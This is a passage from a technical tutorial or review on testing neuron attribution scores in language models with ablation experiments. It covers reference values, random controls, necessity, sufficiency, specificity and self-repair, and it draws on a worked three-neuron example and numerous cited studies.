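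They also replaced the chosen neurons and the relevant attention heads with their average activations. With the top 1,024 neurons, this removed 97.6 percent of the model's preference for the correct verb when they had chosen the neurons with the gradient blocked, and 94.9 percent when they hadn't blocked it. The order was reversed for small sets. The top 16 neurons accounted for 51.7 percent of what the full 1,024 added to the effect of the heads when the gradient was blocked, and 54.9 percent when it wasn't. Double counting could produce this pattern, because a long list based on total effects may include many neurons that share the same paths. But differences of about three percentage points in one model are too small to establish that.

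### Why absolute totals are so large

Some researchers add up absolute scores so that positive and negative contributions don't cancel. The resulting total grows with the number of neurons, even if none of them has anything to do with the concept. Suppose that $n$ neurons have independent, normally distributed scores with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\tau$. Then

$$\text{typical size of the signed sum} = \tau\sqrt{n} \qquad\qquad \text{expected absolute sum} = n\tau\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,n\tau$$

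With the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B and a standard deviation of 0.001 logits per neuron, the signed sum is typically about 0.7 logits and the absolute sum is about 366. Doubling the number of neurons would double the absolute sum but increase the typical signed sum by only 41 percent. We therefore can't use the absolute sum to judge whether a concept is more important in a large model than in a small one, or in a whole layer than in a shortlist.

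Oskin measured how the choice between absolute and net totals affects results on real predictions, using MLP neurons and individual attention-head channels as components. In the median of 18 models, the contributions against the predicted word added up to seven times the net contribution towards it. A single prediction appeared to rest on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when Oskin measured them against the absolute total, but on dozens when measured against the net total. In the 12-layer model, 53 components accounted for 90 percent of the net total.

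A few components can account for a large share of the net total but a small share of the positive total, as in Yu and Ananiadou's results for Llama-7B. If the negative contributions add up to seven times the net, the positive ones add up to eight times the net. A few large positive components can then equal 90 percent of the net while supplying only about 11 percent of the positive total. The remaining contributions nearly cancel out, but that could be because one component is removing what another wrote.

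Oskin's ablations are stronger evidence that few components are needed. The 12-layer model still predicted the same word when Oskin kept only eight components at the position of the prediction and set all other MLP neurons and attention channels there to zero. Keeping eight random components instead never preserved the prediction in 115 attempts. In twelve models trained by others, with up to 7 billion parameters, between two and 16 components were enough. However, the rest of the model still worked normally at all earlier tokens, so these small sets don't explain how the model computed the information they used.

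The cancellation is even greater for connections inside the model. Oskin found that about a dozen upstream components accounted for 90 percent of a neuron's net input, but it took many thousands to account for 90 percent of its absolute input.

An absolute total needs a baseline from the same number of neurons, such as the total for the same neurons on inputs without the concept, or for a random set of equal size from the same layers.

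### Choosing a comparison

To explain how much each layer contributed directly to a concept's effect on a particular prediction, we can add up the layer's signed direct effects, measured relative to an input without the concept. In the three-neuron example, layer 1 contributes 2 logits and layer 2 contributes 3, which add up to the whole difference of 5. Layer 2's larger contribution doesn't mean it is more important to the behaviour. Setting B to its value without the concept removes all 5 logits, while doing the same to C removes only 3.

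Shares of a layer's total are better for judging whether a layer relies on a few neurons or many. They cancel the final divisor and any scale common to all the layer's neurons. But a share doesn't show how much the layer matters. For example, C has 100 percent of layer 2's score because it is the only neuron there. Shares of a net total also become meaningless when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. If a layer's two neurons score +5.0 and −4.9, the first one's share is 5,000 percent. Calculating shares of the positive and negative totals separately avoids this.

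Ranking neurons within each layer prevents the layers with the largest scores from filling the whole shortlist. Shilov and colleagues did this by taking the top five neurons per layer for each prompt. But every layer then gets the same number of places, so the list includes neurons from layers that have no role in the behaviour and leaves out the sixth-ranked neuron in a layer that contributes most to it.

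A global ranking, which ranks units from all layers together, has the opposite problem, though it may be less severe for MLP neurons than for other units. Arora and colleagues ranked units this way by integrated gradients and compared where the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000 were located. The top entries of the MLP blocks' output vectors were highly concentrated in the last two layers, while the top MLP neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

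A global ranking can miss a whole step of a computation. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues list the highest-scoring neurons at each token. The best neuron at the subject, "secretaries", scored 0.151. At "cars", the last word before the verb, 14 neurons scored higher, all in layers 21 to 31 (31 is the last layer). A shortlist of 14 would have contained no neurons at the subject, even though the subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Ranking neurons separately at each token position solves this problem. Yao and colleagues, for example, ranked neurons from all layers at the subject alone.

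None of these studies compares global and within-layer rankings on the same behaviour. A reasonable approach is to make both lists and treat neurons that appear only on the within-layer list as candidates for ablation, since their low global rank may only reflect the scale of their layer.

To measure how much a set of neurons matters to a behaviour, it is better to ablate the whole set at once than to add up the neurons' scores. Ablating the set counts each path once, includes interactions between the neurons, and takes one run per prompt regardless of the set's size. Gema and colleagues relied on this test because their score didn't identify the same individual heads as patching. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the query vectors of their top 50 heads with average values reduced ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, from 0.401 to zero, while doing the same to random sets of heads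 left it between 0.358 and 0.402. They interpret the 50 heads as important collectively, not as 50 individually important heads.

Yao and colleagues also used set ablations to choose the size of the set. They tested the top-ranked neurons at the subject in sets that doubled in size. For each set, they replaced the activations with averages in one test and with values from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number in the other. They then estimated the size of the smallest set that had at least half of the maximum effect on both tests. In Pythia-1B, this was 555 neurons early in training and 31 at the end, although the model already chose the right verb almost every time at the earlier point.

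## Designing interventions that test a score

Ablating a set of neurons measures its effect directly, but the result also depends on how the experiment is designed. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested several published circuits (sets of components that researchers have linked to a behaviour) and found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation often changed the results a lot. An experimenter has to decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate units or connections, what value to replace the original activations with, which tokens to ablate at, whether to destroy a signal or restore one, and whether to ablate the set or everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

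A reasonable procedure for testing a neuron score is:

1. Split the data. Compute the scores and choose the neurons on one part only.
2. Fix the reference value and the outcome measure.
3. Check that the code changes the intended activations and nothing else.
4. Ablate the chosen neurons on the held-out part.
5. Do the same to matched sets of random neurons. The difference measures necessity.
6. Ablate everything except the chosen neurons, which tests sufficiency.
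7. Measure the effect on other behaviours, which tests specificity.
8. Scale the activations up and down in small steps.

### Checking the code and the outcome measure

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for zeroing attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The code zeroed a slice of the attention block's output, where every entry already contains contributions from all the heads. The correct method is to zero the head's own values before the block mixes the heads together. Huang measured the effect of each of the 144 heads with both methods. The results had a correlation of 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

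The same mistake is easy to make with MLP neurons. Neuron 500 is the 500th number before the output weights, while the 500th entry of the block's output is a mixture of all the neurons. Zeroing the wrong one produces no error, so Huang's code first runs tests to confirm that the intervention zeroes the requested values, leaves the others alone, and has no effect once switched off.

Accuracy is often a poor outcome measure. GPT-2 Small answered none of Huang's addition problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. In a copying task, the model saw four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Its accuracy was 99.5 percent, but its average log-probability for the correct word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 percent. An ablation could therefore make the model much less confident without changing many of its answers. The log-probability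 of the correct answer or a logit difference can show changes in both cases.

Huang used half of the 200 copying examples to choose five heads and the other half to test them. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. A ranking of hundreds of thousands of neurons may be less stable, because many more neurons than heads can score highly by chance.

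### How the reference value changes the verdict

In the three-neuron example, A's activation is 8 on every input, B's output feeds C, and the outcome is 9 when the concept is present. The table shows how much the outcome falls when we ablate each neuron in each of three ways. We calculate the means assuming that half of the inputs contain the concept.

| Neuron | Set to zero | Set to its mean | Set to its value without the concept |
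|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

Zeroing A causes a drop of 4 logits, while mean-ablating it causes none, because A's activation doesn't vary across the inputs used. As Miller and colleagues explain, replacing an activation with its mean, or with its value on another input, removes only the information that varies across those inputs.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a real case like A. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered ten multiple-choice questions about capital cities. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons from two layers based on the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed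 the logit difference by about 1 percent at most. The activations had a typical size of 2.53 and usually differed from their average by only 0.12. The model needs this nearly constant signal to answer in this format, but there is no evidence that the signal is related to any particular capital.

These neurons had passed several other checks. Their effects added up almost perfectly and carried over to rephrased questions, and intervening on them lowered the logit difference by 24 percent on ten new questions. A comparison with random neurons can't expose the problem either, because most random neurons don't supply a large constant signal. Only changing the reference value for the same neurons exposed it.

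In other studies, choosing between zero and mean ablation made little difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the damage from the two ablations across grammatical tasks. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five families of models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five families, the average activations were very close to zero, so the two ablations were practically the same intervention, while in GPT-2 the averages were often far from zero. One pass over a dataset is enough to measure the averages and find out which case applies.

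How researchers select the neurons also matters. Yavuz's first experiment selected neurons by the effect of zeroing them. This favours neurons with large constant activations, so it is not surprising that the choice of ablation mattered so much.

Replacing activations with their mean can also leak information. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested which connections in a model of the fruit fly's visual system were enough to reproduce its responses to moving patterns. When the replacement values were averaged over the same film shown to the model, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, and a median of 4.5 connections seemed to be enough. But only three of those sets contained any path from the model's eye to its output, so the averages must have carried the direction of motion. The equivalent mistake in a language model would be to test neurons for French on French text after replacing the other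 activations with means from French text. Taking the means from separate inputs, both with and without the concept, avoids this.

### Matching the score to the intervention

Dhawan's main experiment compared gradient scores with the true effects of ablating connections one at a time. The model has only 604 adjustable connections between types of cell, so Dhawan could ablate every one of them in ten trained versions of the model and measure two responses to motion. The effect of connection $j$ on a response $M$ is

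$$e_j = \frac{M_{\text{normal}} - M_{\text{without } j}}{M_{\text{normal}}}$$

Dhawan ablated connections in three ways, replacing the signal passing through a connection with zero, with its mean over other films, or with its value under a different stimulus. The scores came from attribution patching, and each score assumed one particular replacement. The table gives averages over both responses and all ten versions of the model. The last two columns show how well the scores identified the 20 connections with the largest true effects.

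| Replacement assumed by the score | Replacement used in the ablation | Rank correlation, all 604 | AUROC, top 20 | Top 20 recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 0.93 | 50 |
| Zero | Mean | 0.13 | 0.93 | 49 |
| Mean | Mean | 0.87 | 0.97 | 66 |
| Zero | Different stimulus | 0.12 | 0.94 | 48 |
| Different stimulus | Different stimulus | 0.79 | 0.96 | 57 |

A score's effect sizes are therefore meaningful only for the intervention it was designed to estimate. In the three-neuron example, activation × gradient gives A a score of 4, which is the correct effect for zeroing but not for mean ablation. Someone who tested that score with mean ablation might blame the gradient for an error that comes entirely from the reference value.

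Even the matched scores missed some important connections. The true top 20s had 400 places in total (20 connections for each of two responses in ten models). Attribution patching left 72 of these connections outside its own top 40, and integrated gradients left out 127. Half of the 72 and 44 percent of the 127 were inhibitory, meaning that they reduce the activity of the cells they reach. These shares are not evidence that the methods are worse at finding inhibition, because between 43 and 46 percent of all the most important connections were inhibitory. But a list of only positive scores could leave out many important units, which is a reason to rank units by the size of a score regardless of its sign.

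These are shared connection strengths in a small model of fly vision, so the exact figures won't carry over to neurons in a language model. But the mismatch follows from how the scores are defined, so it can occur in any network.

### Ranking every neuron and finding the top few

In Dhawan's first two rows, the rank correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.13 while the share of the top 20 recovered hardly changes. This can happen because a rank correlation over all units depends mostly on the order of the many unimportant ones. For example, 20 of 1,000 neurons might have large effects. A score that ranks those 20 first, in the right order, and shuffles the other 980 has a rank correlation of only about 0.06. A score that ranks the 980 in the right order but puts the important 20 last has a correlation of 0.88, even though it is useless for drawing up a shortlist and the first score is ideal.

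A low correlation can matter even to someone who needs only the larger effects. When Dhawan compared only connections in the top 100, the mismatched score had a rank correlation of just 0.13, against 0.78 for the matched one, so the mismatch had disrupted the order of the large effects as well as the negligible ones. A claim that one neuron matters twice as much as another requires scores that agree with measured effects in size, and checking whether a score recovers the top few doesn't test that.

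AUROC measures how often an important unit outranks an unimportant one, but it makes a ranking look better than it is when there are very many units. An AUROC of 0.97 means 3 percent of the unimportant units outrank a typical important one. That is about 18 of Dhawan's connections, but nearly 14,000 of the MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. For a shortlist of 40 neurons, it is more useful to count how many of the 40 are important and how many important neurons are missing.

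Shilov and colleagues used a list of this length in their test on Llama's arithmetic neurons, with 256 prompts of each type. They recovered 17 of 28 known neurons for addition, 14 of 15 for weekdays, 20 of 26 for hours and 13 of 16 for months. A random list of 40 from the layer's 14,336 neurons would contain 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons on average, so the score is clearly picking out the right neurons. The task was made easier by searching only the layer already known to matter. It is unclear how many of the other 23 neurons on the addition list are mistakes, because the reference set includes only neurons whose output weights line up with directions that carry the sums. A neuron that helps with addition in another way would not be in it.

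### Matched random neurons

Removing any part of a network may do some damage, so the effect of removing the chosen neurons should be compared with that of removing random ones. The random neurons should at least match the chosen ones in number and layer. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) also describes a control that matches each chosen neuron with another from the same layer whose average absolute activation is within 10 percent. This rules out the explanation that any strongly active neuron would have had the same effect. But activations have no fixed unit, so it would be better to match $\lvert a \rvert \times \lVert w_{\text{out}} \rVert$, the length of the vector the neuron writes.

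The number of random draws limits how strong the evidence can be. If $k$ out of $B$ random sets have at least as large an effect as the chosen set, the usual estimate of the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

With five draws, p can't be lower than 0.17, however large the effect. With 20 draws the minimum is 0.048, and with 1,000 it is 0.001. *FearCaut-Qwen* used 20 draws for each type of control.

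Huang compared the five chosen heads with 1,000 random sets of heads and 1,000 more random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen five. Ablating one of the chosen heads lowered the correct word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched ones. None of the random sets had as large an average effect as the chosen five. To save computation, Huang ablated the heads one at a time and averaged the effects. The experiment therefore shows that these heads have large individual effects, but it doesn't show the effect of ablating all five together.

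Editing the chosen units sometimes works no better than editing random ones. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) altered selected units in several models to stop them repeating themselves, and compared each edit with five matched random edits on 48 new generations. In some settings, the chosen edit led to fewer loops than all five random ones. In others, its result fell within their range, and in one, both kinds of edit left too few loops to compare. The paper therefore treats high-scoring units only as candidates, except where the edit clearly beat the controls.

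A second kind of control keeps the same neurons and changes the content, as Yavuz did with the capital questions. Yavuz also tested questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. Qwen3-1.7B then answered "France" instead of "Paris". Across three models, this patching led the model to prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

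An intervention that produces a specific wrong answer the experimenter predicted is better evidence than one that only lowers accuracy, because almost any damage can lower accuracy. But copying in activations from an unrelated two-step question removed 85 to 92 percent of the correct answer's lead in the median case. Much of the effect was therefore disruption, and Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the intermediate step.

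### Necessity and sufficiency

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the random control into their measure of necessity. If $S$ is the chosen set and $R$ a random set of the same size and composition,

$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{accuracy with } R \text{ ablated} - \text{accuracy with } S \text{ ablated}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

Suppose the intact model gets 90 percent of questions right, and that ablating $S$ lowers this to 30 percent while ablating $R$ lowers it to 80 percent. The necessity of $S$ is then (80 − 30)/90 = 0.56. Without the control, it would be (90 − 30)/90 = 0.67. The same formula works with a logit difference in place of accuracy if the intact model's value is well above zero.

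For sufficiency, the experimenter ablates everything outside the set. Arora and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of the behaviour that survives, where $m$ is the average outcome on held-out prompts:

$$\text{faithfulness}(S) = \frac{m(\text{only } S \text{ intact}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{everything ablated})}$$

"Everything" means every unit of the kind under study. They call the same ratio completeness when they ablate $S$ and leave the rest intact. Completeness should be close to 0, since a high value means the other units can produce the behaviour without $S$.

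In the three-neuron example, the results again depend on the reference value. A neuron we leave intact still responds to its inputs, so C switches off if we set B to zero.

| Set | Faithfulness, reference without the concept | Completeness, reference without the concept | Faithfulness, reference zero | Completeness, reference zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
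| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

When we set ablated neurons to their values without the concept, B and C together are a perfect circuit, because they account for the whole difference between 9 and 4. If we use zero instead, they appear to explain only slightly more than half of the outcome, because A's constant 4 logits then count as part of the behaviour. Necessity and sufficiency need separate tests. For example, ablating B removes the concept's entire effect, but keeping B alone preserves only 40 percent of it, because C is also needed.

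Subtracting the fully ablated outcome in the formula is important. Miller and colleagues describe a common measure that skips this subtraction and divides the remaining logit difference by the original one. If we give all three neurons their values without the concept, the outcome is still 4, so by this measure 44 percent of the behaviour would remain even though no neuron is intact.

Shilov and colleagues found a set of six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B that passed both tests. The set promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured the change in the model's predictions as a KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. Keeping the six and zeroing nearly all of the other 86,010 MLP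 neurons in those layers gave a median of 0.053.

The second result is less surprising than it looks because the researchers also left four always-on neurons intact, along with all attention and every MLP block in the other 26 layers. To check that the six layers mattered, they zeroed everything in them except the always-on neurons, which gave a median divergence of 3.15. The set is sufficient only for what these layers contribute to the last step of the prediction.

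The best individual units don't always make a sufficient set. Dhawan ranked the fly model's connections by their true individual effects, kept only the top ones and set the rest to zero. Reproducing most of the behaviour took a median of 320 of the 604 connections. A more accurate score wouldn't have lowered that number, because the ranking already used exact measurements.

### Specificity, and whether the same neurons recur

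A set can be necessary for one task only because it is necessary for every task. To test for this, Li and Subramani ablated the circuit for each of six tasks and measured accuracy on all six. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice test about colours, and two sets of science questions. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ when they ablate the circuit for task $B$, and there are $n$ tasks, then

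$$\text{specificity gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

A gap of zero means that ablating a task's own circuit does no more harm to the task than ablating another task's circuit.

They also measured whether the same units are important in every example of a task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10 percent of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit $S$ consists of the units that made this list in at least half of the examples. Reuse is the average share of an example's list $C_i$ that belongs to the circuit:

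$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lvert S \cap C_i\rvert}{\lvert C_i \rvert}$$

They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for MLP neurons, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They tested the circuits on 200 other examples per task. They used two scores, RelP and integrated gradients along a path of inputs. The table gives medians for reuse and averages for the rest.

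| Measure | Components, integrated gradients | Components, RelP | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (%) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred from one example to the next. The component circuits did recur, but they were hardly specific to their tasks. Mean ablation and zero ablation gave similar results.

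Some of this contrast comes from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks. With integrated gradients, nearly all of the top 10 percent (24 components) were MLP blocks for every task, so circuits for different tasks could hardly avoid overlapping. Ablating almost every MLP block in a model will also ruin most tasks. For neurons, the top 10 percent is more than 20,000 units per example, many of which probably have tiny effects and are included more or less by chance. That would lower reuse, but neurons also recurred much less than components when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1 percent.

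A score averaged over many examples can miss neurons that matter greatly in only a few of them. Indirect object identification, where the model must choose between two names, seems to be an example. Ablating the neuron circuit for this task left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani investigated a similar result with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. Ablating the 256 features shared across examples left accuracy at 100 percent, but ablating each example's own top features lowered the correct name's log-probability by 12 to 20. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ablating the shared features could have lowered the model's confidence without changing its accuracy, but a fall of 12 to 20 is very large.

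The two scoring methods, RelP and integrated gradients, often disagreed about which components matter. The rank correlation between their scores for the same example averaged only 0.36. The component circuits they produced for the same task shared 23 percent of the units found in either circuit, while the integrated gradients circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent. Some of the disagreement may come from the set-up, because RelP used gradients from the altered prompt alone, while integrated gradients averaged them along the path between the two prompts. Even so, the units in a circuit found with only one method depend partly on which method was used.

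Interventions on neurons can have specific effects in much larger models too. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used attribution patching to find the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Replacing one task's neurons with their values from an altered prompt lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains. The contrast was sharpest for language, where accuracy fell by 20.4 percent on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 percent on tasks in other domains.

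These results also show how much specificity depends on the tasks we compare. Neurons for one grammatical task would look highly specific compared with physics questions, but much less so compared with another grammatical task. As with response scores, the most useful comparisons are with closely related concepts.

Huang's heads did not reliably pass a specificity test. Ablating them lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.139 more on the copying task than on addition, and 7.8 percent of random sets would be expected to match that difference. In a larger run with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056, which 27.4 percent of random sets would be expected to match. The heads did pass in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 Small. However, addition was a poor comparison because GPT-2 Small can't add, so a change in the probability of the correct sum reveals little about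 damage to a working ability.

### Changing activations in steps

Ablation compares only two values of a neuron's activation. Multiplying the activation by a factor $\alpha$ and moving $\alpha$ in small steps shows what happens in between. In the three-neuron example, multiplying B's activation by $\alpha$ gives an outcome of $4 + 5\alpha$, a straight line whose slope matches B's gradient score of 5. That score was too high when C had a bias of −1.5, and in that case the outcome is

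$$4 + 2\alpha + \max(0,\; 3\alpha - 1.5)$$

The line now bends at $\alpha = 0.5$, where C switches on, so the steps reveal where the gradient score stops being reliable.

Arora and colleagues used this method on neuron 8079 in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This neuron had the highest score in a group that they labelled "say a capital". They used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", for which the model has to work out that Dallas is in Texas before it can answer "Austin". They multiplied the neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. Within this range, changing this neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions.

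The model's new answer fits the neuron's proposed role. If the model has identified Texas but no longer takes the step from a state to its capital, we would expect it to answer "Texas". If the neuron only helped the model produce sensible text, scaling it would be more likely to cause random errors. Scaling other neurons from the same layer in the same way would show how unusual the result is.

The researchers also scaled whole groups of neurons for the question about Dallas, and five of the six groups changed the top answer in line with their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is weaker evidence because the researchers picked a factor between −4 and 4 separately for each group. Being able to choose from that range makes some change in the answer likely, and a factor of −4 may push neurons far outside their normal range.

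Sometimes scaling neurons' output has effects that don't fit their proposed role. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tested neurons that supposedly promote false answers. If they do, suppressing them should raise a model's accuracy and amplifying them should lower it. In Gemma 3 4B, suppressing nine such neurons lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, and doubling their output lowered it slightly, to 49.0 percent. Both changes also lowered accuracy in a medical version of the model.

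The significance test that the paper cites as confirmation that the neurons matter compared the suppressed model with the intact one, not with the random controls. Suppressing random neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy to 48.2 percent, so only about one percentage point of the drop is specific to the chosen neurons. Accuracy fell whether the chosen neurons were suppressed or amplified, so the simplest reading is that the models work best with these neurons at their usual strength, which is no evidence that the neurons cause false answers.

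## Explaining disagreement between scores and interventions

A neuron can have a high score and still make no difference when we ablate it. The score may be wrong, or other parts of the model may compensate for the missing neuron. A large ablation effect may mean that the neuron matters to the concept, or only that the ablation broke something else. The direction of the disagreement narrows down the possible causes, and a further experiment can usually separate them. We should first check whether the score and the ablation use the same reference value, since a mismatch can produce disagreement in either direction.

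### High score, little effect: redundant neurons

Several neurons may promote the same words, so removing any one of them may have little effect on the model's predictions. Shilov and colleagues found this in a group of six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". On 100 prompts where the group had already passed their tests, they zeroed all other MLP neurons in the group's six layers except the always-on ones. Then they tried all 64 combinations of keeping and removing the six neurons. The table gives the mean KL divergence from the original predictions for some of these combinations.

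| Neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except 11888 (layer 14) and 3846 (layer 5) | 0.65 |
| All except those two and 14182 (layer 12) | 2.20 |
| Only 11888 and 3846 | 0.07 |
| Only 3846 and 14182 | About 0.2 |
| Only 11888 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing the six neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, but removing all six together destroys the prediction. Neuron 11888 restores most of the behaviour by itself, but neurons 3846 and 14182 can largely replace it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

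Some of this redundancy could come from the outcome measure. Suppose that six neurons each add 2 logits in favour of a vowel and don't interact, and that the vowel is 4 logits behind without them. With all six, it leads by 8 logits and has a probability of 99.97 percent. Removing one neuron lowers the probability to 99.75 percent, a divergence of only 0.001. Removing all six lowers it to 1.8 percent, a divergence of 4.0. Removing one neuron has little effect here because the probability is so close to 1, not because the other neurons compensate. Measuring the logit difference between words with an initial vowel and other words would distinguish these two explanations, because removing a neuron lowers that difference by the neuron's full contribution if the contributions add up, and by less if other neurons compensate.

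A group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 behaves very differently. It helps the model copy a name from earlier in the prompt, such as a file name. Removing neuron 6134 in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so ordinary single-neuron ablation may be enough to find it. Both groups passed the same group-level tests, which shows that a group being necessary is weak evidence about whether its individual members are.

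We can test for redundancy by ablating sets of neurons of increasing size. In Onami and colleagues' seven tasks, suppressing up to about 100 of the top-ranked neurons hardly changed accuracy, which clearly declined between 100 and 1,000. This fits redundancy, but it would also fit a behaviour that depends on many neurons with small separate effects. We can distinguish these explanations by measuring effects on a logit difference and comparing the effect of ablating a set with the sum of its members' individual effects. Redundancy makes the joint effect larger than the sum.

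### High score, little effect: self-repair

Later layers can also offset the loss of a component, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction, then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts to measure the total effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that rely on it.

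Two changes in the later layers explained this disagreement. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, which is called the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the top prediction's logit also lowered it less. These changes were strongest when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70 percent of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

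McGrath and colleagues use a simple formula to show how the two changes differ. Let $x$ be a component's contribution, which is normally $u$, and let $f$ be the contribution of a later component, so that the outcome is

$$y = x + f$$

If the later component erases the first one's output, then $f = -x$, and $y$ is 0 both before and after we set $x$ to zero. If the later component is a backup, then $f$ is 0 normally and $u$ when $x$ is set to zero, so $y$ is $u$ both before and after. In both cases the first component has a direct effect of $u$ and a total effect of zero, and the later component's contribution rises by $u$. But the first component never influenced the prediction if its output was erased, whereas it normally produces the prediction if the later component is a backup. To tell the cases apart, we have to look at the later component's contribution in the intact model, which is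 negative for erasure and zero for a backup.

Erasure is common even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families.

### How much do models repair?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text and at the level of single attention heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

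$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

for the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and losing this contribution lowers the token's logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In several families of models, many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair on average. But the amount varied enormously between tokens, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation made the correct token more likely. No fixed correction factor can therefore turn a measured ablation effect back into the effect without self-repair.

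Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the normalisation divides everything else by a smaller number. Suppose a token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.3 of it, and removing the head makes the divisor about 2 percent smaller. The remaining 14.7 logits grow to 14.7 × 1.02 ≈ 14.99, which hides almost the entire effect. This rescaling affects a logit difference much less. If the same head contributes 0.3 to a lead of 2 logits, the lead still falls by about 0.27.

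Rushing and Nanda estimate that in many layers, normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. They call this a rough guide, partly because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to avoid extreme values.

Another part of the repair comes from small numbers of MLP neurons. Most of these neurons normally counteract the head, and they counteract it less after the ablation. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for 10 percent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of the cases examined. However, the neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16 percent of tokens. An experimenter therefore can't prevent self-repair by freezing a short, fixed list of neurons.

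### Is self-repair a response to damage?

Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it has one. In their view, the units that seem to compensate for an ablated neuron were already responding to it before ablation, and ablation only changes what they respond to.

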